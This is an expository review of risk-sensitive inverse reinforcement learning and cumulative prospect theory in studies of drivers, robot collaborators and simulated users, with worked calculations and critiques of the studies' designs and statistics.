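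The scheme suits the 2017 method better than the 2018 one. In the 2018 method, Singh and colleagues fixed the directions of the envelope's faces in advance, so a new direction has no obvious meaning. To narrow participant 2's range for deceleration, an experimenter would need situations in which a narrow envelope and a wide one predict different actions.

### Results with simulated experts

Chen and colleagues first tested the scheme on single-step decisions, in which the demonstrator considers only the next disturbance. The test used six simulated experts as demonstrators and consisted of 30 episodes of 100 steps. Chen and colleagues report that active sampling made the estimates converge faster and vary less, but they show these results only as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the gain.

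At one draw every two seconds, as in the 2017 game, 100 steps would take 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The minute used for fitting had 30 draws, so an experimenter with that much time would care mainly about the first third of the curves. The lower variance may matter as much as the speed, because a person usually takes part in one session, and a scheme that is good on average can still give that person an uninformative sequence.

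Chen and colleagues also say that the scheme guarantees unbiased convergence. Their reasoning is sound if the driver has a fixed envelope and no lapses, because the choice of manoeuvres then affects the order and number of the cuts but not their validity. A simulated expert with a fixed envelope meets this condition by construction.

### The driving test

The demonstrators in the multi-step test were people driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Chen and colleagues do not say how many there were. They report that the leader drew from three manoeuvres with fixed probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, but these sum to 1.1, so at least one must be wrong.

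Chen and colleagues seem to have applied the active scheme only afterwards, to the recorded driving. At stage 25, for example, the scheme gives the three manoeuvres probabilities of 0.3802, 0.4227 and 0.1971. The third manoeuvre would therefore have occurred about half as often as its printed probability of 0.4 implies.

This shows that researchers can calculate the scheme's choices from human driving. But nobody seems to have followed an actively chosen leader, so it is still unknown whether drivers who did would reveal their envelopes sooner. The recordings can't answer this, because if the scheme had chosen a different manoeuvre at stage 25, the driver would have been somewhere else at stage 26, and what they would have done there was never recorded.

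A proper test would put one group of drivers behind a random leader and another behind an active leader, with the same number of draws for each. The researchers would then compare how well the fitted envelopes predicted each group's driving behind a new, random leader. The test could also show whether the scheme helps people like participant 9, whose irregular driving may have been a bigger problem than a lack of informative situations.

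### When the leader changes the odds

Chen and colleagues concede that people adapt to the disturbances they see. This is a serious problem for the method, because the leader's manoeuvres are also the driver's only evidence of how likely each one is.

Suppose participants do not know the probabilities of the leader's three manoeuvres, one of which is slowing down. Thirty draws contain about ten slow-downs if the manoeuvres are equally likely, and about 15 if the active scheme keeps the probability of a slow-down near 0.5144. A driver who starts by treating the manoeuvres as equally likely, as if each had already happened once, would then estimate the probability of a slow-down at 11/33 (0.33) when following the random leader and 16/33 (0.48) when following the active one.

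In the earlier example with two gaps, a risk-neutral driver keeps the long gap when the probability of braking is above 0.375. The same driver would therefore keep the short gap behind the random leader but end up with the long one behind the active leader, so the experiment would cause the caution it was meant to measure.

Permanent cuts make this worse. In the example where the best gap in metres is ten times the probability of slowing down, a driver who starts with an estimate of 0.33 keeps a gap of 3.3 metres. The cut then removes every probability above 0.33. When the driver's estimate reaches 0.48, the gap grows to 4.8 metres, but the algorithm has already ruled out 0.48, the probability that explains this gap.

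The active scheme would also complicate the instructions and the comparison with RN-IRL. In 2018, Singh and colleagues told participants that the leader's manoeuvres did not depend on their driving. That would be false with an active leader, because each choice depends on the cuts from the participant's earlier driving. Participants who knew this might drive strategically. RN-IRL, the risk-neutral baseline, assumes that drivers know the leader's true probabilities, but an active leader has a different set at every draw.

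Experimenters could avoid the problem by choosing the driver's situations without changing the leader's odds. A simulator could start each trial at a chosen gap and speed, then draw the leader's manoeuvre from fixed probabilities. Participants would learn the same odds whichever trials they got. The driving would be less natural, however, because participants would no longer choose how to position themselves before the trial began.

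### Telling people the odds

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* uses another way to spare the person from having to learn the odds. In each round of its one-period version, the learner sets the probability of every outcome under every available action, and the person chooses an action knowing these probabilities. The odds can safely change between rounds because the person doesn't need to infer them from past outcomes. The method therefore measures aversion to risk when the odds are known, which neither driving experiment could do.

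This method also tolerates mistakes better than the 2017 cuts. For each candidate on its list of possible costs and attitudes to risk, the learner calculates how much worse each answer is than the best one. It gradually reduces the weight of candidates for which the answers look poor, so one careless answer need not eliminate the right candidate. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, who developed the method, prove that the weight concentrates on the true candidate as the number of random questions grows. In their simulations, the learner identified the true candidate significantly faster when an algorithm chose the questions than when they were random.

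Setting the probability of braking separately for each action can also distinguish the two drivers in the earlier example who switched to the long gap at the same probability. One was risk-neutral with a cost of 18 for a near miss, and the other had a cost of 10 and used CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$. The experimenter can make the leader brake with a probability of 0.17 if the driver keeps the short gap and never if the driver keeps the long one. The long gap then has a cost of 4. The risk-neutral driver keeps the short gap because its expected cost is 0.17 × 18 + 0.83 × 1 = 3.89. For the risk-averse driver, the weight on braking doubles to 0.34, so the short gap has a CVaR of 0.34 × 10 + 0.66 × 1 = 4.06 and the driver prefers the long one.

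But the differences are so small that noise would easily hide them. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, the risk-averse driver would choose the long gap 51 per cent of the time and the risk-neutral driver 47 per cent. An experimenter would have to repeat the question many times or find one that separates the two drivers more clearly.

The driving experiments also had no rule for deciding when a participant had driven enough. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) offers one for a related problem. Risk in this paper is the possibility that the robot's learned behaviour will perform badly, not the demonstrator's attitude to uncertain costs. The robot asks for demonstrations where its behaviour might generalise worst and stops when it can perform the task safely enough. A similar rule in the 2017 game might have kept participant 9 driving for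 longer than a minute.

No experiment published since 2019 appears to have tested actively chosen hazards with human drivers. Besides the problem of changing odds, people may not want to take part. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ratliff and Mazumdar were already looking for ways to obtain the most informative demonstrations, but they warned that people might opt out if this exposed them to very high risks. Participants in a simulator can stop, but other drivers on a road have not agreed to take part. Singh and colleagues hoped that autonomous cars would one day actively infer the risk preferences of people around them, but a car that braked hard to test the driver behind would put that driver in danger.

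## Prospect theory as a rival, and studies with robots, 2019 to 2026

Both driving experiments compared RS-IRL only with a risk-neutral model. Several later studies of drivers and robot users instead fitted cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people actually choose. Under CPT, a person can be cautious about rare hazards and reckless about likely ones, which CVaR does not allow. The studies report that CPT predicts people's behavior better than rival models do, but most used baselines that had little chance of fitting the data, and in some, people only answered questions about what they would do.

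### Gains, losses and distorted probabilities

In CPT, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as what they have now. If $x$ is the size of the gain (or, when negative, of the loss), its value is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{b} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The exponents $a$ and $b$ are usually a little below 1, so the difference between $10 and $20 matters more than the difference between $110 and $120. $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Tversky and Kahneman reported, 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for $\lambda$. Someone with these values refuses a coin toss that wins $20 or loses $10, because the win counts for 20 to the power 0.88, or 14.0, while the loss counts for 2.25 times 10 to the power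 0.88, or 17.1.

People in this theory also distort probabilities. A common formula, due to Prelec, is

$$w(p) = \exp\!\big(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\big).$$

At $\gamma = 1$ there is no distortion. At $\gamma = 0.61$, a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.079 and a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.45, so rare events get too much weight and likely ones too little.

When a gamble has several possible losses, their weights depend on how the losses rank. The worst loss, with probability $p_1$, has weight $w(p_1)$. The next worst, with probability $p_2$, has weight $w(p_1 + p_2) - w(p_1)$, and so on. The same rule applies to gains, starting from the best gain.

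Suppose someone with $b = 0.88$ and $\gamma = 0.61$ has a 5 per cent chance of losing $500, which is an average loss of $25. The weight on the loss is 0.14, and this person would pay up to about $54 to avoid the gamble. If the chance of the loss rises to 95 per cent, the average loss is $475 but the weight is only 0.85. This person would now pay at most about $415 to avoid the gamble, and so would rather take it than lose $420 for certain.

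### Where CPT parts from a coherent measure

CVaR fits the same scheme if costs are valued in proportion to their size and the weighting function is $w(p) = \min(p/\alpha, 1)$. At $\alpha = 0.127$, it gives a 1 per cent hazard a weight of 0.079, the same as Prelec's formula. But it gives a 50 per cent hazard a weight of 1, compared with 0.45 under Prelec's formula.

Part of this contrast is specific to CVaR. The sum of 93 per cent of the expected cost and 7 per cent of the worst possible cost is also a coherent risk measure, and its weights are much closer to those of CPT than CVaR's are.

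| Probability of the hazard | CPT ($\gamma = 0.61$) | CVaR ($\alpha = 0.127$) | 93% expected cost, 7% worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 |

CPT gives likely hazards less weight than their probability, which no coherent measure can do if it never values an uncertain cost below its expected value. Such a measure must give a hazard with a 95 per cent probability a weight of at least 0.95. An experiment with only rare hazards could easily miss this difference, because the first and last columns of weights agree closely for probabilities up to 10 per cent.

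Changing the stakes is another possible test, though a less reliable one. Positive homogeneity implies that a person with a coherent risk measure makes the same choice when every cost is ten times as large. CPT makes the same prediction if $a = b$ and the reference point is zero, even though its value function is curved, because multiplying every outcome by 10 then multiplies the value of every gamble by the same number. Tversky and Kahneman's exponents are equal. Under CPT, stakes can affect preferences if the exponents differ and a gamble mixes gains with losses, or if the reference point is not zero.

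Adding a fixed amount to every outcome would be a better test. The person in the earlier example refuses to toss a coin for a gain of $20 or a loss of $10. With $10 added to every outcome, the choice is between $10 for certain and a coin toss for $30 or nothing. The toss now has a CPT value of 9.0, compared with 7.6 for the certain $10, so the person accepts it. Translation invariance rules out this reversal for anyone with a coherent risk measure. But the test assumes that participants keep the same reference point. If they quickly come to regard the extra $10 as theirs, they will see the same gain and loss as before and refuse again.

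Each driving experiment kept the leader's odds and the stakes fixed, so neither could separate the theories. With a single set of odds, an analyst can usually find an envelope that puts about as much weight on a slow-down as CPT would. But the odds differed between the experiments. With $\gamma = 0.61$, CPT gives the 2017 probability of a slow-down, 0.025, a weight of 0.11, and the 2018 probability, 0.3, a weight of 0.33. In the simplified calculation for backing off, which ignores the curvature of the value function, CPT lowers the 2017 threshold from 39 to about 8, but the 2018 threshold only from 2.3 to 2.1. A driver who used CVaR with $\alpha = 0.23$ would also give a slow-down a weight of 0.11 in 2017, but would treat it as certain in 2018.

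If the same people had played both games, their driving could have shown which theory described them better. The envelope inferred for participant 2 in 2018 had a weight of 0.5 to 0.85 on deceleration, which is further from risk neutrality than CPT with these parameters would predict. This is only weak evidence against CPT, because the participant did not know the odds and may simply have preferred a long gap.

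### Choices in surveys

Risk-sensitive IRL can estimate an envelope without knowing the probabilities of outcomes. CPT, as roboticists use it, distorts probabilities that it is given, so it suits tasks in which the researcher sets them. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used four such tasks to test whether CPT would help robots anticipate people.

| Task | Participants | What they did | Odds and rewards |
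|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 30, online | answered "accelerate" or "stop" | light turns red with probability 5% or 95%; $500 ticket |
| Cup tower, survey | 50, online | chose a tower after watching videos | 20 points for certain, or 105 with probability 20% |
| Cup tower, laboratory | 10 | stacked cups beside a robot arm | same as in the survey |
| Maze | 17 | moved through a grid | 95% chance of one set of rewards, 5% of another |

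In the yellow-light task, participants answered questions about an imagined drive in which they were returning a rental car and approaching a traffic light. If they stopped, they would be late and have to pay a fine. If they ran a red light, they would get a ticket. Some questions stated the probability of a red light, some gave a record of what had happened to 380 earlier cars, and some gave no figure. Half of the questions had an eight-second time limit, and the rest had none.

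Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the light would turn red only 5 per cent of the time and accelerating had the higher expected reward. They did pay attention to the rewards, since they chose the better option in 93 per cent of control questions where the expected rewards were far apart. Misjudged probabilities are also a less likely explanation for their choices than in the driving games, because most people still stopped when the question stated the odds. But people may dislike running a red light for reasons other than the ticket, such as the danger of a collision, and the analysis treated that dislike as a distorted view of risk.

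Kwon and colleagues' baseline, which they call the noisy-rational model, applied the Boltzmann rule to expected rewards. Their risk-aware model applied the same rule to CPT values. They measured error as the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual shares of people who stopped, so lower is better. The CPT model averaged −5.7 and the baseline −3.3. The two were about equally accurate when a red light was likely, so the CPT model's whole advantage came from the questions with a 5 per cent chance of a red light.

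This result was almost guaranteed because, as in the earlier example with two gaps, the Boltzmann rule cannot predict that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward. CPT has five more parameters and can match nearly any split. Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same answers they used to fit them, so the comparison does not show that CPT would predict new answers better. They acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce.

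The significance tests are also hard to interpret. The tower survey had 50 participants, but the reported test has 29 degrees of freedom, which instead matches the 30 samples of the model parameters that the researchers drew when fitting the yellow-light data. The tests therefore seem to measure variation between fits rather than between people.

#### A choice that ordinary CPT gets wrong

The cup-tower survey had the same weakness. Participants could build a stable tower for 20 points or an unstable one that had an 80 per cent chance of collapsing but earned 105 points if it stood. The unstable tower was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, so the baseline predicted that people would usually choose it, but they overwhelmingly chose the stable one.

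With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 and $\gamma = 0.61$, CPT also predicts the choice of the unstable tower. The tower's 20 per cent chance of success gets a weight of 0.26, so the tower has a value of 15.8, compared with 14.0 for the stable one. Overweighting small probabilities makes an unlikely gain more attractive. Kwon and colleagues could fit the choices only because they let the parameters vary.

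Many other models would also have fitted. Someone who does not distort probabilities prefers the stable tower if the exponent of their value function is below 0.97, which is ordinary expected utility theory with a very slightly curved value function. Someone who uses CVaR prefers it if $\alpha$ is below 0.988. A risk-neutral person prefers it if they estimate the unstable tower's chance of success at 19 per cent instead of 20. Participants had to estimate this chance from five videos, one of which showed a success, so an error of this size would not be surprising.

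#### Three risk models and 82 shoppers

Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, compared CPT with CVaR as well as with expected risk, which makes their study more relevant to the driving experiments. The 82 participants were affiliated with a university, aged 21 to 32 and mostly engineers. In an online survey set during the COVID-19 pandemic, they imagined shopping for a delivery service and chose one of three paths through a grocery store. The shortest took five minutes and passed the most sick people, the longest took 20 minutes and passed the fewest, and the third lay between them. The survey gave the chance that each sick person would cough at the shopper. Each participant made nine choices with different risks.

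The researchers calculated which paths three kinds of shopper would prefer: one who minimised expected risk, one who was risk-averse and one who was insensitive to risk. They then measured how far each participant's choices were from each shopper's preferences, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

| Comparison | How the score is calculated | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-risk pattern | deviation from this pattern | 0.4 |
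| Risk-averse pattern | deviation from this pattern | 0.3 |
| Risk-insensitive pattern | deviation from this pattern | 0.3 |
| CVaR | smaller of the expected-risk and risk-averse deviations | 0.3 |
| CPT | smallest of all three deviations | 0.2 |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that CPT captured people's decisions more accurately than CVaR or expected risk. But their scoring method guarantees that CPT fits at least as well as the other two models, even if people choose paths at random. The score for CPT is the minimum of three numbers, and the score for CVaR is the minimum of two of those three.

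Their justification is that CPT can represent all three attitudes and CVaR only two. But a more flexible model does not necessarily predict better. A fair test would use some of each person's nine choices to decide which pattern the person follows and the rest to check the prediction. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that nine choices per person are too few for an explicit comparison of the models.

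Other findings from the survey do not depend on this scoring. None of the 82 participants matched the expected-risk pattern in all nine choices. The risk-averse and risk-insensitive patterns were about equally accurate on average, and each matched at least one participant's choices perfectly. People thus seem to differ in their attitude to risk, as the driving experiments also suggested.

Participants also completed the General Risk Propensity Scale, which asks them to rate statements such as "I enjoy taking risks in most aspects of my life". Their answers were not significantly related to the paths they chose ($p = 0.94$ for the most preferred path and 0.66 for the least preferred). A general questionnaire may therefore be a poor way to check whether a driver with a cautious envelope is really averse to risk.

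### When people had to act

#### Building a tower beside a robot

In the laboratory version of the cup task, ten people from Stanford stacked cups with a robot arm that tried to pick up cups they did not want. Each participant first had ten practice trials, which gave them a rough idea of how often the unstable tower fell. They then built one tower with the robot using the noisy-rational model and one with the robot using CPT.

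Participants built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the same cup as the participant and had to plan a new movement. With the CPT robot, participants finished sooner ($t(9) = 2.89$) and the arm travelled a shorter distance ($t(9) = 2.24$). Kwon and colleagues report both differences as significant at the 0.05 level, but the difference in distance is significant only in a one-sided test, because the two-sided threshold with ten participants is 2.26.

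This is evidence that a better forecast of a person's choice makes a robot a better partner, which neither driving experiment examined. The evidence is not specific to CPT, because a robot that used CVaR, or one that counted which tower people had built in practice, would also have predicted the stable tower. Participants rated the CPT robot as more efficient, but their preference for working with it was not significant at the usual level ($p < 0.07$).

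#### Rare gains and rare losses in a maze

The maze task gives CPT better support, because Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters to each person's moves in one game and tested them on a second. The 17 players could see two grids with the same walls but different rewards. They did not know which grid they were in, but there was a 95 per cent chance it was the first. They had two minutes per game, too little time to calculate the best route carefully. CPT gave the test routes a significantly higher likelihood than the baseline did ($p < 0.05$).

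Two of the choices show why. In one, 12 of the 17 players took a 5 per cent chance of 25 points instead of a certain 2 points, although the gamble averaged only 1.25 points. In the other, 15 players took a certain 0.9 points, with a 5 per cent chance of 0.1 more, instead of 1.6 points with a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, although the option they turned down had the higher average. At least ten players must have made both choices, so they were risk-seeking in the first and risk-averse in the second.

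A person who uses CVaR would not go for the 25 points, because CVaR never gives a favourable outcome more weight than its probability. CPT accounts for both choices because, at $\gamma = 0.61$, it gives a 5 per cent chance a weight of 0.14, which makes the possible gain more attractive and the possible loss more threatening.

But a single mistaken probability would also explain both choices. A risk-neutral player who thinks the second grid has a 10 per cent probability values the long shot at 2.5 points, which is more than 2, and values the option with the possible loss at no more than 0.6 points, which is less than 0.9. As in the driving experiments, there is no comparison with a risk-neutral person whose beliefs the analyst estimates. The maze results therefore favour CPT over CVaR, but they do not show that a curved value function or loss aversion is necessary. They also do not rule out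 coherent measures in general, because an envelope that contained only this mistaken belief would predict the same two choices.

#### Drivers at a real roundabout

In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) used recordings of real traffic, where a driver's mistake could have had physical consequences. They selected 67 encounters at a roundabout entrance with no stop sign, each between a driver who wanted to merge and a driver already in the roundabout. The model had to predict whether the merging driver would yield, which has a certain result, or go first, which is a gamble on whether the other driver will give way.

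The researchers estimated the model in three steps.

1. They used maximum-entropy IRL to find how much drivers care about speed, acceleration, smoothness and safety, using driving in which there was no such decision to make. This resembles the use of the react phases in 2017.
2. They calculated the probability that the other driver would yield from how soon each car would reach the crossing point. If the merging driver would arrive three seconds earlier, the formula gives a probability of 95 per cent.
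3. They fitted the exponent of the value function and the exponent of the probability weighting to the drivers' decisions.

The CPT model predicted 95.45 per cent of test decisions correctly, while a rule based only on arrival times predicted 81.82 per cent. A neural network reached 97 per cent when one-second pieces of the same encounter could appear in both the training and test data, but only 65 per cent when the researchers put each encounter entirely in one set or the other. The lower figure better indicates how the network would do with new drivers.

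The difference between CPT and the arrival-time rule may come from very few decisions. The two percentages equal 21/22 and 18/22, so if the test set contained 22 decisions, CPT was right about three more of them than the arrival-time rule was.

Sun and colleagues did not compare CPT with expected utility using the same estimated costs. The arrival-time rule contains no costs, so the improvement may come from the IRL step rather than from CPT. The fitted value function was almost a straight line, with an exponent of 0.98. All the outcomes counted as gains, so loss aversion had no role. That left only the probability weighting, whose exponent of 0.67 indicates that drivers overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

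This exponent is difficult to interpret because nobody measured the probabilities. The weighting turns a probability of 95 per cent into about 0.84. If other drivers actually yield 84 per cent of the time in that situation, the merging drivers are judging the odds correctly and the arrival-time formula is wrong. Counting how often drivers yielded at each difference in arrival time would help to settle this, though 67 encounters would not be enough. (There also seems to be a slip in the published formula for going first, in which the weight on the other driver yielding falls as the probability of yielding rises.)

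#### Odds and stakes that rise together

A task from psychology comes closer to the experiment needed to test the theories. In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019), 23 students in Beijing pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned 10 points, and students could cash out at any time, but if a balloon burst they lost the points from it. The chance of a burst rose with each pump, from 1 in 128 at the first to 1 in 99 at the 30th, when 290 points were at stake.

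The best strategy was to stop after 64 pumps, but the students averaged 29. Bursts lowered this average by ending some trials early, but the students chose to stop in 74 per cent of trials. A student who declines the 30th pump acts as if the chance of a burst were at least 1 in 30, about three times the true value. CVaR and CPT can both produce this caution, but so can a mistaken belief about the odds, which the students had to discover for themselves.

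Liu and colleagues used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL rather than fitting either theory. Most of their 11 features described earlier trials. They divided the students by how much they pumped and found that the more cautious group relied more on whether the balloon had burst at the same point in the previous trial. This suggests that some of what looks like a fixed attitude to risk is a reaction to recent bad luck. A driver who has just seen the leader brake may likewise leave more room at the next draw, but neither RS-IRL model lets the envelope change in this way.

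Each student completed 30 trials, which Liu and colleagues considered too few to fit a separate model to each person. The 2017 experiment used the same number of draws to fit a separate envelope for each participant.

### Learning what a user wants from a robot

If people do distort probabilities, a robot that ignores this may learn the wrong goals from them. Tung and colleagues tested this idea in July 2026 with simulated users, who compared pairs of possible actions for a simulated robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. The users' preferences depended on five factors, including how close the robot came to pedestrians and whether it hit them. Some users judged actions by expected utility and others by CPT, either with Tversky and Kahneman's values or with a stronger profile in which $\lambda$ was 3 and the probabilities were more distorted.

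Two algorithms then tried to learn what each user wanted. One assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the CPT parameters along with the user's priorities. Tung and colleagues measured regret, which is how much worse the robot's learned choices are than the best choices, judged by the user's own standard. The CPT learner had substantially lower regret for both kinds of CPT user, but the expected-utility learner did better for expected-utility users because CPT's extra parameters made learning less efficient.

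Like risk-neutral IRL in the driving examples, the expected-utility learner can mistake caution for a stronger dislike of collisions. If a user gives a 1 per cent chance of collision a weight of 0.079, a risk-neutral learner will infer that they mind collisions about eight times as much as they do. If the chance then rises to 50 per cent, the learner will greatly overestimate how much the user wants to avoid a collision.

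The results are as expected, given that each learner assumed either the right or the wrong kind of user. They do not show which kind is more common, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The simulation is also not ideal for rare events, because it estimated the outcomes of each action from 50 runs. A collision with a true probability of 1 per cent would not occur in about 60 per cent of such samples, and in the rest it would appear at least twice as likely as it is.

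### Drones and the announced follow-up experiments

In 2017, Majumdar and colleagues announced an experiment to infer the risk preferences of people piloting drones in cluttered environments, and in 2018 Singh and colleagues announced a test on an autonomous car. The drone experiment does not seem to have been published, and it is unclear whether the car test took place.

Piloting a drone would be a good test of a risk envelope. Gusts of wind are natural random disturbances, and a pilot who expects them can keep further away from obstacles. Wind would also test whether the prepare-react model works when people do not know exactly when the next disturbance will come, which a leading car that manoeuvres on a fixed schedule cannot test.

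*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes a human experiment with some of these features. Participants steered a simulated drone through a two-dimensional grid to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The drone drifted, so it did not always move as they intended. The trials varied in volatility, number of obstacles and urgency. After each trial, participants rated how dangerous the environment had been, from 0 to 100.

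Unlike the two driving experiments, this one measured belief separately from the person's route, using danger ratings. However, the researchers summarised each route with a "Strategy Index" and did not try to recover a risk envelope from the controls. Such data might allow a direct comparison between RS-IRL and CPT, provided each person flew enough trials under each level of volatility.

Coherent measures remain common in robotics for judging the robot's own plans. *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses CVaR in this way for a drone that hands objects to a worker. The analysis varies the worker's position at random and calculates how badly the handover could miss its requirements in the worst cases. The random positions follow a fixed distribution, so the modeled worker does not step back when the drone comes too close.
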